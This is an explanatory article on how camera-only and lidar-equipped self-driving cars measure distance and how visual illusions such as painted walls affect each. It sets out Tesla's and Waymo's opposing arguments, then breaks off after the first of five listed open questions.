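# Camera-only and lidar perception in self-driving cars: how visual illusions affect each

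## How cameras and lidar measure distance, and what a visual illusion is

A self-driving car can measure how far away things are with cameras, lidar, or both. Lidar sends out laser light and computes distance from the light that returns. If a wall is painted to look like open road, a camera in front of it captures an image of a road, while lidar receives a strong reflection from the wall. Testers drove Teslas at walls like this in 2025, which revived an older argument about which sensors a car needs.

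Tesla builds the best-known camera-only system, whose only outward-looking sensors are cameras. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, adds lidar and radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, usually in less detail than lidar. Contrary Research's *Cameras Versus Lidar in Austin* (2025) counts eight cameras on a Tesla and 29 on Waymo's fifth-generation car, which also has six radars and five lidars. The basic Autopilot and more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) systems that Tesla sold in 2025 were driver assistance, so a human had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Waymo's taxis have no human driver to catch a mistake.

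Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* explains that lidar and radar are active sensors, which emit a signal and measure what comes back. Cameras are passive and depend on existing light. The difference is obvious at night, but it matters just as much for measuring distance. An active sensor can measure distance by timing its signal, while a camera records only the brightness and color of the light arriving from each direction.

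### Timing a pulse of light

The basic equation of lidar, as Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, gives it, is short:

distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

The calculation divides by two because the light travels out and back. Light covers about 300,000 km per second, so a pulse returns from a wall 50 m away after about 333 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm, whether the wall is 10 m or 100 m away.

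In the most common design, a laser fires a pulse a few nanoseconds long, a detector turns the returning light into a voltage, and a timer records when the voltage crosses a set level. If that level is too low, sunlight and other stray light trigger the timer, and the lidar records a surface where there is only air. If it is too high, the lidar misses faint echoes from dark or distant surfaces. In his analysis, Guo sets the level at five times the background noise, which keeps the chance of a false trigger below 3 in 10 million for each comparison the circuit makes. He defines the lidar's maximum range as the distance at which half the pulses still register.

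Paint can change the strength of a lidar echo by changing how much laser light a surface reflects. The strength also depends on distance, angle and the clarity of the air, but the arrival time depends only on distance. Lidar can therefore still measure the distance to every part of a painted wall, except any patch so dark that its echo falls below the trigger level.

Each lidar pulse measures the distance in one direction. The lidar repeats this across its field of view, and each direction with its distance gives a point in three-dimensional space. These points form the point cloud. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) also includes the intensity of each return in the output. The point cloud contains nothing else, so it has no color or printed text. A stop sign appears as a small flat octagon on a pole, and a traffic light has the same shape whether it is red or green. Intensity can show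 a contrast between light and dark materials, but the positions of the points do not depend on it. A painted wall 50 m away appears as an upright sheet of points at 50 m.

The lidar point cloud is also sparse at long range. Huang (2026), in *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving*, notes that a lidar with 128 scan lines places only a few points on a vehicle 200 m away. A camera with a long lens may capture the same vehicle in thousands of pixels.

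### Why one image leaves distance open

Each pixel of a camera collects light from one direction. A small object nearby and a large one far away can fill exactly the same pixels, and the image alone is not enough to tell them apart. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example, in which photographs of a blank wall taken from 1 m and 5 m can look identical. In an example closer to driving, Leaf Jiang says in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that it is difficult to tell an adult at 50 m from a child at 25 m. Leaf Jiang's company, NODAR, sells two-camera distance systems and so has a stake in the point.

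The pixels alone don't settle how far away a surface is, so a camera system needs other information. In current systems, much of it comes from a depth network, a neural network trained to estimate the distance from the sensor to the surface shown at each point in an image. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to train one. In the first, engineers pair each image with measured distances and adjust the network until its estimates come close to them. For road scenes the measurements usually come from lidar, so a car without lidar may well run a network that was trained on lidar data. Lidar measures only some of the points in an image. In KITTI, a widely used collection of driving images, only about 5 percent of the pixels in an image have a lidar distance. In the second, the network trains on pairs of views or on video, and is trained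 to produce depths that make one view line up with the next.

Liu and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of output. Relative depth gives the order and proportions of a scene but not its size, so multiplying all the depths by the same positive number fits the image equally well. Metric depth gives distances in meters, which a car needs to decide when to brake.

A network trained on those images learns cues, which are regularities that link how a scene looks to its layout. The *DepthCues* (2024) benchmark tests vision models on six cues that people use. One is perspective, which makes the edges of a straight road converge toward the horizon. Another is familiar size, since a car that spans few pixels is probably far away. The grain of asphalt looks finer with distance, near things cover far things, and shadows show how surfaces tilt. The sixth is height in the image, because on flat ground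 an object farther away meets the road closer to the horizon. Painters have used the same six cues for centuries to show depth on a flat canvas, and a painted road can fool a depth network because it has the same cues.

In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) pasted cars into street scenes to test which of these cues a network called MonoDepth uses. When they changed both the car's size and its height in the image, as real distance would, the network's distance estimates changed to match. When they changed only the height, the estimates still changed with it, but they were more scattered and somewhat too long. When they changed only the size, the estimated distance stayed the same.

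The height cue gives an object's distance as the camera's height above the road times its focal length, divided by how far below the horizon the object touches the ground in the image. (The focal length, in pixels, is the number of pixels an object would span if it were as wide as it is far away.) With a camera 1.5 m up and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a bumper that meets the road 60 pixels below the horizon is 50 m away. The method works for objects of any size, but it assumes a flat road and a known camera angle, and MonoDepth corrected for only 60 to 71 percent of a shift in the horizon. Van Dijk and de Croon also found that the network needed a strong edge where the object touched the ground, a serious weakness for a car. When they pasted a refrigerator and a dog into the road, neither of which appeared in the training images, the depth map showed flat, empty asphalt.

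Newer networks are far larger than that one and train on far more varied images, but they still have trouble with absolute distance. Jiang and colleagues ran 11 recent designs on 4,406 everyday photographs and counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had estimated distances within a factor of 1.25 of the true ones. The best design failed on 7.7 percent of the images. In 79 percent of all the failures, the network got the shape of the scene right and only its size wrong. Many of the images that most designs failed on showed empty tabletops, and putting objects on the table reduced the average error in scale for 10 of the 11 designs.

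In the same test, networks seem to judge distance better in driving images than in tabletop scenes. On KITTI, a recent network called MoGe-3 failed on 0.3 percent of images, and 93 percent of its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. That is a wide margin. For an object at 50 m, any estimate from 40 m to 62.5 m counts as right, and the difference would matter to a driver. These are also research networks working on single photographs, while a car has several cameras and a stream of video.

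### Two cameras at once

Stereo finds depth by comparing two views taken at the same moment from slightly different places. A nearby object shifts a good deal between the two images and a distant one hardly at all; hold up a finger and close one eye and then the other to see it. The size of the shift, in pixels, is the disparity, and the distance between the two cameras is the baseline. Then:

depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

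Huang treats a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.3 m as typical for a pair of cameras on a truck. With these values, an object at 50 m has a disparity of 2,000 × 0.3 / 50 = 12 pixels. If the matching software is wrong by one pixel, the estimated distance changes by about 4 m, to 54.5 m if it finds 11 pixels or 46.2 m if it finds 13.

At longer range the same pixel costs much more. Jiang, Holzel and colleagues (2026), in *Fisheye Stereo Vision*, derive the rule by asking how fast disparity changes with distance:

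depth error = depth² × disparity error / (focal length × baseline)

Depth enters as a square, so twice the distance means four times the error. For the pair of cameras above, with the lidar timing alongside:

| Distance | Lidar round trip | Stereo disparity | Shift from a one-pixel stereo error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 167 ns | 24 pixels | about 1 m |
| 50 m | 333 ns | 12 pixels | about 4 m |
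| 100 m | 667 ns | 6 pixels | about 17 m |
| 200 m | 1,333 ns | 3 pixels | about 67 m |

At 200 m the rule is only a rough guide, because the error is larger when the distance is overestimated. A disparity of 4 pixels gives 150 m, and 2 pixels gives 300 m.

Good matching finds the shift to a fraction of a pixel. Jiang, Holzel and their co-authors at NODAR assume an error of 0.2 pixels, which would reduce the distance error at 50 m to about 0.8 m in this example. Moving the cameras farther apart also helps, but the width of the vehicle limits their separation to about 2 m, according to *Depth Sensing Beyond LiDAR Range* (2020). At that separation, an error of a full pixel leads to a distance error of about 0.6 m at 50 m. With either method, the error still grows with the square of the distance.

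The same formula applies to a single camera. According to *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), when software calculates distance from an object of known width, that width replaces the baseline. A car 1.8 m wide therefore gives a better distance estimate than two lenses 0.3 m apart, provided the car really is 1.8 m wide. If the software has the width wrong by half, the distance will also be wrong by half, however sharp the image.

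Stereo does not depend on prior knowledge of the object. Huang stresses that it can measure the distance to fallen cargo or an odd-shaped vehicle as readily as to a car, because it only has to find the same patch of surface in both images. This matching can fail on a blank white panel, which has no detail to match, or on a row of identical fence posts, where too many patches look alike.

It is unclear how much Tesla's cars use stereo to measure distance. Kilian Weinberger, a computer-vision researcher at Cornell, told IEEE Spectrum that the company probably relies on learned cues, since its front cameras sit too close together to triangulate. Miller writes that Tesla uses overlapping cameras for stereo and also compares images over time. Both could be right at different ranges. For two lenses 5 cm apart, with the same focal length as before, the disparity at 50 m would be 2 pixels, and an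 error of up to one pixel could put the object anywhere from 33 m to 100 m away. The same pair would work quite well at 5 m.

### One camera on a moving car

A moving car's camera creates a baseline, the distance between two viewpoints, as it travels. At 20 m per second (72 km/h), the camera advances 2 m in a tenth of a second, so two video frames serve as views from different places. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021) links this method's popularity to stereo cameras never becoming standard equipment on cars. *Crafting Monocular Cues and Velocity Guidance for Self-Supervised Multi-Frame Depth Learning* (2022) shows that the baseline between frames is longer when the camera moves faster, so a car creeping through traffic gains little from comparing them.

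Forward motion is also less useful than sideways separation. As the car advances, everything stationary in the image spreads outward from one spot, the point the car is heading toward. *End-to-end depth from motion with stabilized monocular videos* (2018) derives depth from this spreading. For a car driving straight ahead with its camera facing forward, the result comes to:

depth = distance traveled × (distance from the heading point / shift − 1)

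Both quantities in the fraction are in pixels, and the first comes from the later image. Suppose a post stands 3 m to the side of the car's path and is 50 m away after the car has moved 2 m. With the same 2,000-pixel focal length, it appears 120 pixels from the heading point and has moved outward 4.6 pixels. A mark only 0.3 m off the path has moved less than half a pixel, and something exactly on the path does not move at all. The method is therefore weakest straight ahead, where the car is about to go. It improves with more time between images: over a full second, or 20 m of travel, the post shifts 34 pixels. The same outward movement can reveal that a road is painted on a wall, because its points move as a wall's do.

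The formula also assumes that the object stands still. If a car ahead moves at exactly the same speed as the car carrying the camera, its image does not shift between frames, and the formula places it infinitely far away. Different combinations of distance and motion can produce the same shift. *DORT* (2023) analyzes this ambiguity and reduces it by using more frames and assuming that vehicles briefly hold a steady speed. Using more frames takes time, which was a problem for the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns, who in 1994 fitted two Mercedes sedans with cameras and drove them on European highways. Miller recounts that the cars needed several frames to locate another vehicle, which made them dangerous when someone cut in sharply.

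Modern driving networks combine these methods. Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built one such network, *DVGT-2*, for online driving. It takes images from all the car's cameras and compares regions within each image, then across cameras, then with stored results from recent frames. For every pixel it produces a point in space, in meters, and it plans the car's path at the same time. The output resembles a lidar point cloud but is denser, though each point is an estimate. Single-image depth estimation also influences the results, because Zuo and colleagues trained the network on depth maps from a single-image network, after filtering out the doubtful ones.

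Joining cameras to lidar is an example of sensor fusion, which combines readings from several kinds of sensor into one description of the scene. *DrivingDepth* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Baidu, uses each sensor to make up for the other's weakness. Cameras capture the full layout but don't give dependable distances, while lidar gives distances only at scattered points, which do not always line up with the edges in the image. The paper's network keeps the camera's layout and uses the lidar points to correct its scale, pixel by pixel. It still has to estimate the distances between those points. On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, the average error was about 11 percent of the distance.

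### Illusions, poor images and two kinds of mistake

A visual illusion, for a car as for a person, is a clear image that misleads the viewer about the scene. A painted wall is the simplest driving example. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 3,000 scenes of five kinds: paintings on walls and floors, printed pictures, videos playing on screens, holograms, and mirrors or other reflective surfaces. Single-image networks misjudged depth in pictures and videos, which contain the depth cues the networks have learned. A stereo pair of cameras locates a picture on its flat surface, but stereo matching failed on glass and mirrors. A reflection shifts between the two cameras just as a real object behind the glass would, so the formula gives the distance to an object that is not there.

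Unlike a visual illusion, a degraded image lacks information because of glare, fog, rain, dust or darkness. Contrary Research describes a recording from a Phoenix dust storm, shown by Waymo at a Google event in May 2025, in which lidar detected a pedestrian who was not visible on the camera. The camera image wasn't misleading, but it contained too little information to show the pedestrian. Waymo had an incentive to choose an example that favored lidar. Miller points out that rain, snow and fog can block lidar pulses too.

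Poor images and visual illusions call for different remedies, though arguments about Tesla often confuse the two. A cleaner lens or a more sensitive camera helps with dust and darkness, but if a wall is painted to look like a road, it only produces a sharper picture of that road. A poor image also tends to show signs such as low contrast or washed-out pixels, which a system can detect and respond to by slowing down. An illusion has no such signs, so the car may drive into it at full speed.

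Either problem can lead to one of two mistakes. The first is a missed obstacle, a real object that the system treats as free road. In May 2016 and March 2019, Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of white tractor-trailers crossing highways in Florida, and both crashes were fatal. According to Miller, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the vision systems had failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. These crashes are closer to the degraded image than to the illusion, because the problem was a lack of contrast. They are also imperfect evidence about camera-only driving, because Tesla did not begin to drop radar until 2021.

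A false obstacle is something the system reacts to even though nothing solid is there. For example, a car might brake hard on a clear highway because a billboard shows a life-size pedestrian, and the vehicle behind could then hit the car. A phantom is a flat projected or displayed picture of an object that a car mistakes for the object itself.

A car may miss a real obstacle when it meets a painted wall, or react to a nonexistent one when it sees a phantom. A designer cannot eliminate both errors simply by tuning the system. Lowering the trigger level in Guo's lidar makes the sensor detect more faint objects but also produces more false detections in empty air, and raising it reduces both. Software that decides whether a patch of pixels requires braking faces the same tradeoff, with less certain numbers.

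## The case for cameras alone and the case for adding lidar

Before Tesla chose otherwise, nearly everyone building self-driving cars used several kinds of sensor. Miller traces this practice to the races for driverless vehicles that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007. Stanford's car, which won in 2005, carried five laser scanners, a color camera and radar. If dust blocked the camera and the lasers, the radar could still detect metal obstacles. Carnegie Mellon's car, which won in 2007, had sensors worth more than $250,000. In 2009 Google put Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, in charge of the project that became Waymo. The project used cameras, lidar and radar from the start. In 2016 Tesla began to fit all its cars with cameras and computers meant for eventual self-driving, but no lidar.

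### The argument from human sight

Tesla's leaders argued for using cameras alone at an event called Autonomy Day in April 2019. Elon Musk, the chief executive, called lidar "a fool's errand" and compared extra sensors to having a whole bunch of appendixes. Andrej Karpathy, who then directed AI at Tesla, pointed out that the people in the audience had driven there with their eyes and brains, without lasers. He argued that a car has to interpret images whatever other sensors it has, because engineers design signs and traffic lights for people to look at. He said lidar "gives a false sense of progress and is ultimately a crutch." Presumably he worried that a team with lidar would get a working car early and put off the harder job of interpreting images.

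In a 2021 post quoted by Contrary Research, Musk again argued that because people drive with "eyes & biological neural nets", cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution for self-driving. On an earnings call in early 2025, he repeated that people drive "without shooting lasers out of their eyes."

Human drivers show that the light reaching two small lenses carries enough information to drive by, provided a good enough brain processes it, but not that a given camera is as good as an eye. Miller points out that the eye has separate cells for dim light, and that cameras still can't match it after dark. Drivers also hear sirens and feel the tires lose grip. The point about hearing is weaker now that Tesla's driving network takes in sound and the car's own motion as well as video. Unlike eyes, a car's cameras cover every direction at once and never tire.

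Human driving is a modest standard, since human drivers cause about 1.19 million deaths worldwide each year, according to Miller. Meeting that standard would also do little to protect a car from visual illusions, because a painting that fools a driver could also fool a machine that sees exactly as well.

### "Not a sensor problem"

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, put the claim more strongly at the ScaledML conference in January 2026. "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem," he said, according to New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy’s 'need AI, not sensors' claim*. He believes the cameras already capture enough information and the difficulty is extracting it.

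*A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) gives the example of a Tesla that was following a car on a highway when the car began to spin. The Tesla braked at about 4 m/s², slowing by about 14 km/h each second, before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back into the lane. More exact distances alone would not have produced that decision, because the software had to treat a slightly odd movement as the start of a crash.

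Tesla relies on its customers' cars to find enough rare events of this kind to train on. Elluswamy's *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) estimates that the fleet can produce 500 years of driving every day. Nearly all of it is dull, so Tesla collects only selected clips. Small networks detect particular scenes, and other triggers select clips in which the software's prediction differed from what happened. By Miller's figures, Tesla had over a billion miles of data from cars with Autopilot in 2019, while Waymo had about 10 million from its own vehicles.

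Cornell researcher Kilian Weinberger told IEEE Spectrum that cameras are "dirt cheap compared to lidar", so Tesla can put them in every car it sells and collect data from all of them. But he also said that each additional batch of data helps less than the one before, and that no fleet can supply training examples of an event that has never happened. A wall painted to match the road behind it is close to such an event.

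Tesla partly addresses this problem with simulation. The company trained a second network that generates video for all eight cameras and changes it in response to steering and braking. Engineers can take a recorded scene, make another vehicle cut across the road, and check how the driving network responds. They could in principle also add a painted wall, although the scenes Elluswamy showed involved ordinary traffic and pedestrians.

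### From video to steering

Miller lists eight cameras on a Tesla with the company's Hardware 4 computer: three facing forward with different focal lengths, two in the side pillars, two on the fenders and one at the back. Tesla estimates that the cameras can detect vehicles about 250 m ahead on highways. Elluswamy says the cameras have a resolution of 5 megapixels and that some Teslas have seven of them.

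A single neural network takes in the video, the route, the car's speed and steering, and sound, and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. Engineers call this design end-to-end because no separate program lists the objects in the scene or plans a path around them. Elluswamy argues that a list of objects loses information, such as how uncertain the software was about each object. He also doubts that anyone could write explicit rules for some choices, such as whether to drive through a puddle or cross into the oncoming lane to avoid it.

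The network has to discard almost everything it receives. At 36 frames per second, the rate of Tesla's simulated video, eight 5-megapixel cameras produce about 43 billion pixels in 30 seconds. Elluswamy estimates the input over 30 seconds at roughly two billion tokens, the small pieces of data that a network processes, and the output at two tokens. He warns that the network may learn a coincidence instead of the real reason for an action. Painted walls are a good test of this. In nearly all driving video, pixels that look like open road do show open road, so a network could drive very well for years by relying on that correlation, which does not hold for a wall painted to look like open road.

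The same network can also model the scene in three dimensions. It can mark which parts of space are occupied, or it can use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, colored blobs in space and adjusts them until pictures drawn from them match the camera images. The standard version of Gaussian splatting does badly with video from a car moving straight ahead and can take half an hour. Tesla's version is a neural network that produces the blobs in hundreds of milliseconds, and Elluswamy says the scene keeps its structure even from viewpoints far from any camera.

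A good model of this kind should show a painted wall as an upright surface. The accuracy of Tesla's models is hard to judge because Elluswamy showed pictures of them in a 2025 talk but did not compare them with measured distances. Elluswamy calls the models auxiliary outputs, useful for training the network and for finding out why it made a mistake. The car acts only on the steering and acceleration commands, so it does not have to build the blob model as it drives, and a correct model would not guarantee that it brakes.

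### Why Tesla removed radar

Until 2021, Teslas had a forward-facing radar as well as cameras. That April, according to Claims Journal (2021), Musk told investors that radar was one of the last "crutches" the company wanted to drop. In May, Tesla announced that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would have no radar, and named the camera-based system Tesla Vision. The Model S and Model X lost radar in February 2022, according to Motor Authority, and Tesla dropped its short-range ultrasonic sensors the same year.

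At a computer-vision conference in June 2021, Karpathy gave the technical reason for dropping radar. He said the camera-only system, trained on more than 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes) of video, significantly outperformed the older system that used radar. Musk's reason was that radar and cameras sometimes disagree, and he trusted the cameras because they were more precise. A third motive was his general approach to design, which Miller sums up in Musk's phrase "the best part is no part." Leaving out a sensor saves its cost and removes something that could break.

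Karpathy's comparison does not show that cameras beat lidar, because the system they beat used Tesla's old radar, which gave far less detail than a lidar. Radar data also helped train the camera-only system that replaced it, since Tesla had added that data to the training video. Weinberger was skeptical of the larger plan but thought the decision to replace radar made sense.

Fortune (2021) reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars in the United States, withdrew its top designation from Teslas without radar but kept it for those that still had radar. The institute did this as a precaution before testing the new system, and had not found that the cars had become worse.

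Miller writes that Tesla brought radar back in late 2023, as a high-resolution unit in Hardware 4 whose readings went directly into the neural network. But Elluswamy didn't mention radar in January 2026, when he listed the inputs as video, navigation, the car's motion and sound. Both accounts could be accurate if some cars carry a radar that the current driving software ignores.

### Driverless Teslas in late 2026

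Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys and a safety monitor in each. In January 2026 it opened rides without a monitor to the public. Until then, critics had for years been able to answer Tesla's argument for cameras alone by pointing out that no Tesla carried passengers without a human supervisor.

By Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, its taxis had driven over 380,000 miles unsupervised in six cities in two states. Elluswamy told investors that this proved the experts wrong, because cameras had been enough without lidar, radar or detailed maps, according to Longport's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript*. He also said there had been no major accidents, but 380,000 miles is too short a distance to prove much about safety. Tesla estimates that the average American driver goes about 505,000 miles between major collisions, so an ordinary driver would often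 cover 380,000 miles without one.

James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that Tesla announced on September 3 that its fleet had driven more than a million unsupervised miles. On December 2 the company put its total at over 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not say whether this included supervised driving. If it did not, the fleet must have averaged about 100,000 miles a day between the two announcements, or 77 miles for each of its roughly 1,300 current vehicles. A taxi could drive that far in a day, but only a clearer statement from Tesla would establish whether the total includes supervised miles.

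The fleet now includes the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, which operates in Austin and Dallas and is due to start in Miami on December 10. Waymo is still much larger. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla had driven more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week, while Waymo drove seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August.

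A camera-only car can carry passengers through a city with nobody at the wheel. The dispute is now about how safe such a car can become.

### Waymo's argument about a ceiling

At Startup School, an event run by the investment firm Y Combinator in August 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argued against relying on cameras alone. He granted Tesla's main point, that people drive with their eyes, and said cameras are therefore a reasonable choice for a company that wants to roughly match human drivers or build a system that assists them. Waymo wants a car that is far safer than a person and has no human driver to take over. For that goal, Dolgov said, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early" (Electrek, *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*).

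Dolgov bases his reasoning on how much work it takes to improve reliability. Raising the share of dangerous encounters a system handles from 99 percent to 99.9 percent cuts its failures from one in 100 to one in 1,000, a step engineers call adding another nine. He estimates that each nine takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. A company may therefore choose the technology that improves fastest at the start, assume that the improvement will continue, and find that it stops before the system is reliable enough for a driverless car.

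Better software can prevent many camera failures, but it cannot recover a pedestrian who left no trace in the pixels. Suppose glare or darkness causes this in one dangerous encounter out of 10,000. The cameras' failure rate then cannot fall below one in 10,000, however good the software becomes. If lidar failed in one encounter out of 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both sensors would fail together in only one out of 10 million. The real gain would be smaller, since heavy fog can make cameras and lidar fail together. Marc Pollefeys, a computer-vision professor at ETH Zurich, made a similar argument to IEEE Spectrum when he said that three different sensors would almost never make the same mistake at the same moment.

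Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, disagrees with Elluswamy about how much information cameras capture. "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much," he said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo tried training its models without one or more of its three kinds of sensor, and found visibility far better with all three. The interview gives no figures, and the tests used Waymo's own models, which the company designed around several sensors.

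Dolgov's public evidence consists mostly of recorded incidents. Besides the pedestrian in the Phoenix dust storm, he showed people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. In each recording, the camera image was nearly useless and the lidar showed the people clearly. These examples show that camera-only perception has a ceiling in principle, but Waymo chose them, and they don't show how often such situations occur or how well a camera-only company's software would have handled them.

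These are all degraded images, not illusions. A clear image of a painted wall may contain clues that the wall is flat, so Elluswamy's claim that the cameras have enough information is more plausible for painted walls than for dust storms. Waymo has one example closer to an illusion. In a collection of Dolgov's remarks, Buteau describes lidar helping to show that a stop sign in a camera image is only a reflection in a shop window.

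### Three kinds of sensor, one account of the scene

Waymo's current, sixth-generation hardware has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, along with microphones that pick up sirens (Waymo, 2024). The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* gives the same numbers for the Ojai, the vehicle that began carrying public riders with this hardware in May 2026. The cameras, lidars and radars total 23, down from 40 on the fifth-generation car.

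| | Tesla (Hardware 4) | Waymo (sixth generation) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 8 | 13 |
| Camera resolution | 5 megapixels | 17 megapixels for the main imager |
| Lidars | 0 | 4 |
| Radars | none in the driving software's listed inputs | 6 |
| Range the company gives | about 250 m, for vehicles on highways | up to 500 m, all sensors together |

Waymo (2026) explains that the company was able to remove more than half its cameras because the new ones are sharper. The car cleans its own sensors, and short-range lidars add exact distances to the camera images of nearby people and opening car doors. Waymo's and Tesla's cars therefore differ in their cameras as well as in their use of lidar. If a Waymo stops for something that a Tesla hits, the reason may be the lidar, the extra cameras or their higher resolution.

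Dolgov also said the different sensors are "not backups to each other," rejecting the common idea that lidar is there in case a camera breaks. Each sensor has its own encoder, a network that turns raw readings into a form the rest of the system can use, and the software merges the results into a single view. Cameras provide color, lidar provides shapes, and radar provides speed and works through fog. Waymo (2025) says the system combines all three over time to produce a list of objects and their meaning. A faint lidar echo and a dim patch of pixels, each too weak to act on alone, could together be enough to identify a pedestrian.

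Waymo has also described its sensors as backups. Its 2024 announcement said that a self-driving car needs redundancy to provide "safe backup functions", and Dolgov himself gave an example. A tree branch had covered a sensor on one Waymo and the wipers could not remove it, so the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. The sensors evidently work together when all are clear, and the car can still use the rest when one is blocked.

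Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to dozens of carmakers, builds a backup into its robotaxi system. Miller explains that one part can drive with cameras alone and another with lidar and radar alone, and that the two run side by side. The misleading image on a painted wall would not affect the lidar and radar part, which would detect an obstacle. The system would still need a rule for what to do when the parts disagree, which is the difficulty Musk raised about radar.

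Other robotaxi companies side with Waymo. Contrary Research names Baidu, Zoox and Pony.ai among those that combine sensors. In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, Laura Major, chief executive of Hyundai's robotaxi company Motional, says that newer rivals often reach "90% performance" quickly with cameras alone and give smooth rides in most situations, but that this isn't enough once the driver is gone. Motional's cars have lidar and radar, and the company reports over two million autonomous miles without an at-fault crash. These companies' agreement is some evidence for combining sensors, since they pay for the extra equipment, but they also have reason to defend what they have already bought.

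### Software, testing and where the car may drive

Some engineers think the argument about sensors gets too much attention, and some of the support for this view comes from Waymo. In *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, Mathews (2025) reports that Waymo's Thirumalai called lidar and radar "an additional safety net" but would not say directly whether camera-only cars were safe for public roads. He said one had to consider "the whole process" by which a company builds, tests and validates a system. He added that it would be great if another company matched Waymo's safety at the same scale with different sensors.

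Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists sensors first and detailed maps second. The other eight lessons concern software, simulation, testing, governance and experience. One is that a driving network should not have final control of the car. A separate program in Waymo's cars checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and stops the car from following a dangerous one. Although Elluswamy disagrees with Waymo, he also regards evaluation as the hardest part of the work.

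Alex Kendall, who heads the British company Wayve, wants software that can drive many kinds of car with different sensors. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he contrasts this with older systems that depend on detailed maps and a lot of hardware. Unlike Tesla, Wayve does not treat additional sensors as a mistake. A carmaker could start with cameras and add lidar later, keeping much of the software.

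Limits on where and how fast a car may drive can matter as much as any of this. In October 2025 Elluswamy described the Austin service as running below 40 miles per hour. A car that reacts in half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 36 m to stop from 40 miles per hour and about 97 m from 70. With a typical truck's stereo pair, a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 2 m at 36 m and by about 16 m at 97 m. A speed limit can therefore make up for a good deal of weakness in the sensors. Weather limits help too. Miller describes a Waymo in dense San Francisco fog that found a safe place to pull over and ended the trip.

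This third view is probably right about safety as a whole, but it is less convincing about illusions. A program that checks planned paths can reject one that leads into a wall only if the wall appears in its data. If it uses the same mistaken data as the driving network, it will approve the path. Slower driving gives the car more time to correct an early mistake and makes a collision less severe, but it does not help a camera distinguish a painted road from a real one.

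Comparing Tesla with Waymo is difficult, as the third view shows, because the companies differ in their maps, software structure, testing and the roads they use, as well as in their sensors. Even a large gap between their crash records would not show how much of it was due to lidar.

### What lidar costs now

When Tesla decided against lidar, price was perhaps its best argument. An early automotive lidar from Velodyne cost more than $75,000 in 2007. Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car.

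Lidar prices have fallen sharply since then. In June 2025 Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture-capital firm, put the price of a unit at around $200 from the Chinese maker Hesai and around $500 from the American company Luminar. These are lidars for ordinary cars, and a robotaxi needs several, some with much longer range. Contrary Research also cites a 2024 estimate of $12,700 for all the sensors on Waymo's fifth-generation car, compared with $400 for Tesla's. Waymo does not publish the cost of the sixth generation, but it says the spread of lidar in consumer cars has helped reduce it. Quartz (2026) cites a report that Waymo aims to bring the cost of driving hardware below $20,000 per vehicle.

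How much the remaining difference matters depends on who buys the car. If a taxi lasts 200,000 miles, the $12,300 gap between those 2024 estimates adds about 6 cents a mile. A family would pay it upfront for equipment it might seldom need. Tesla's plan to collect data from every customer's car made sense when lidar cost $75,000, because fitting one to each of 500,000 cars would have cost $37.5 billion. At $200 each, the sensors would cost $100 million, before installation and the computing needed to use them. Dolgov warns against ruling out lidar because of today's price, which he says has "a fairly short shelf life."

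Mobileye, which built its reputation on cameras, stopped developing its own lidar in late 2024, partly because of "better-than-expected cost reductions" in lidars from other suppliers. Its robotaxi system still includes lidar, which the company decided to buy instead of make. Waymo has moved slightly toward Tesla's approach by using fewer sensors and larger neural networks, but it still calls a mixture of sensors "indispensable". Tesla's Elluswamy maintains that cameras are enough.

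### Five points of disagreement

For visual illusions, the dispute comes down to five questions that experiments and road records can help to answer:

1. **Can cameras detect that a picture is flat?** If Elluswamy is right that the images contain enough information, better software should be able to tell a painted road from a real one.
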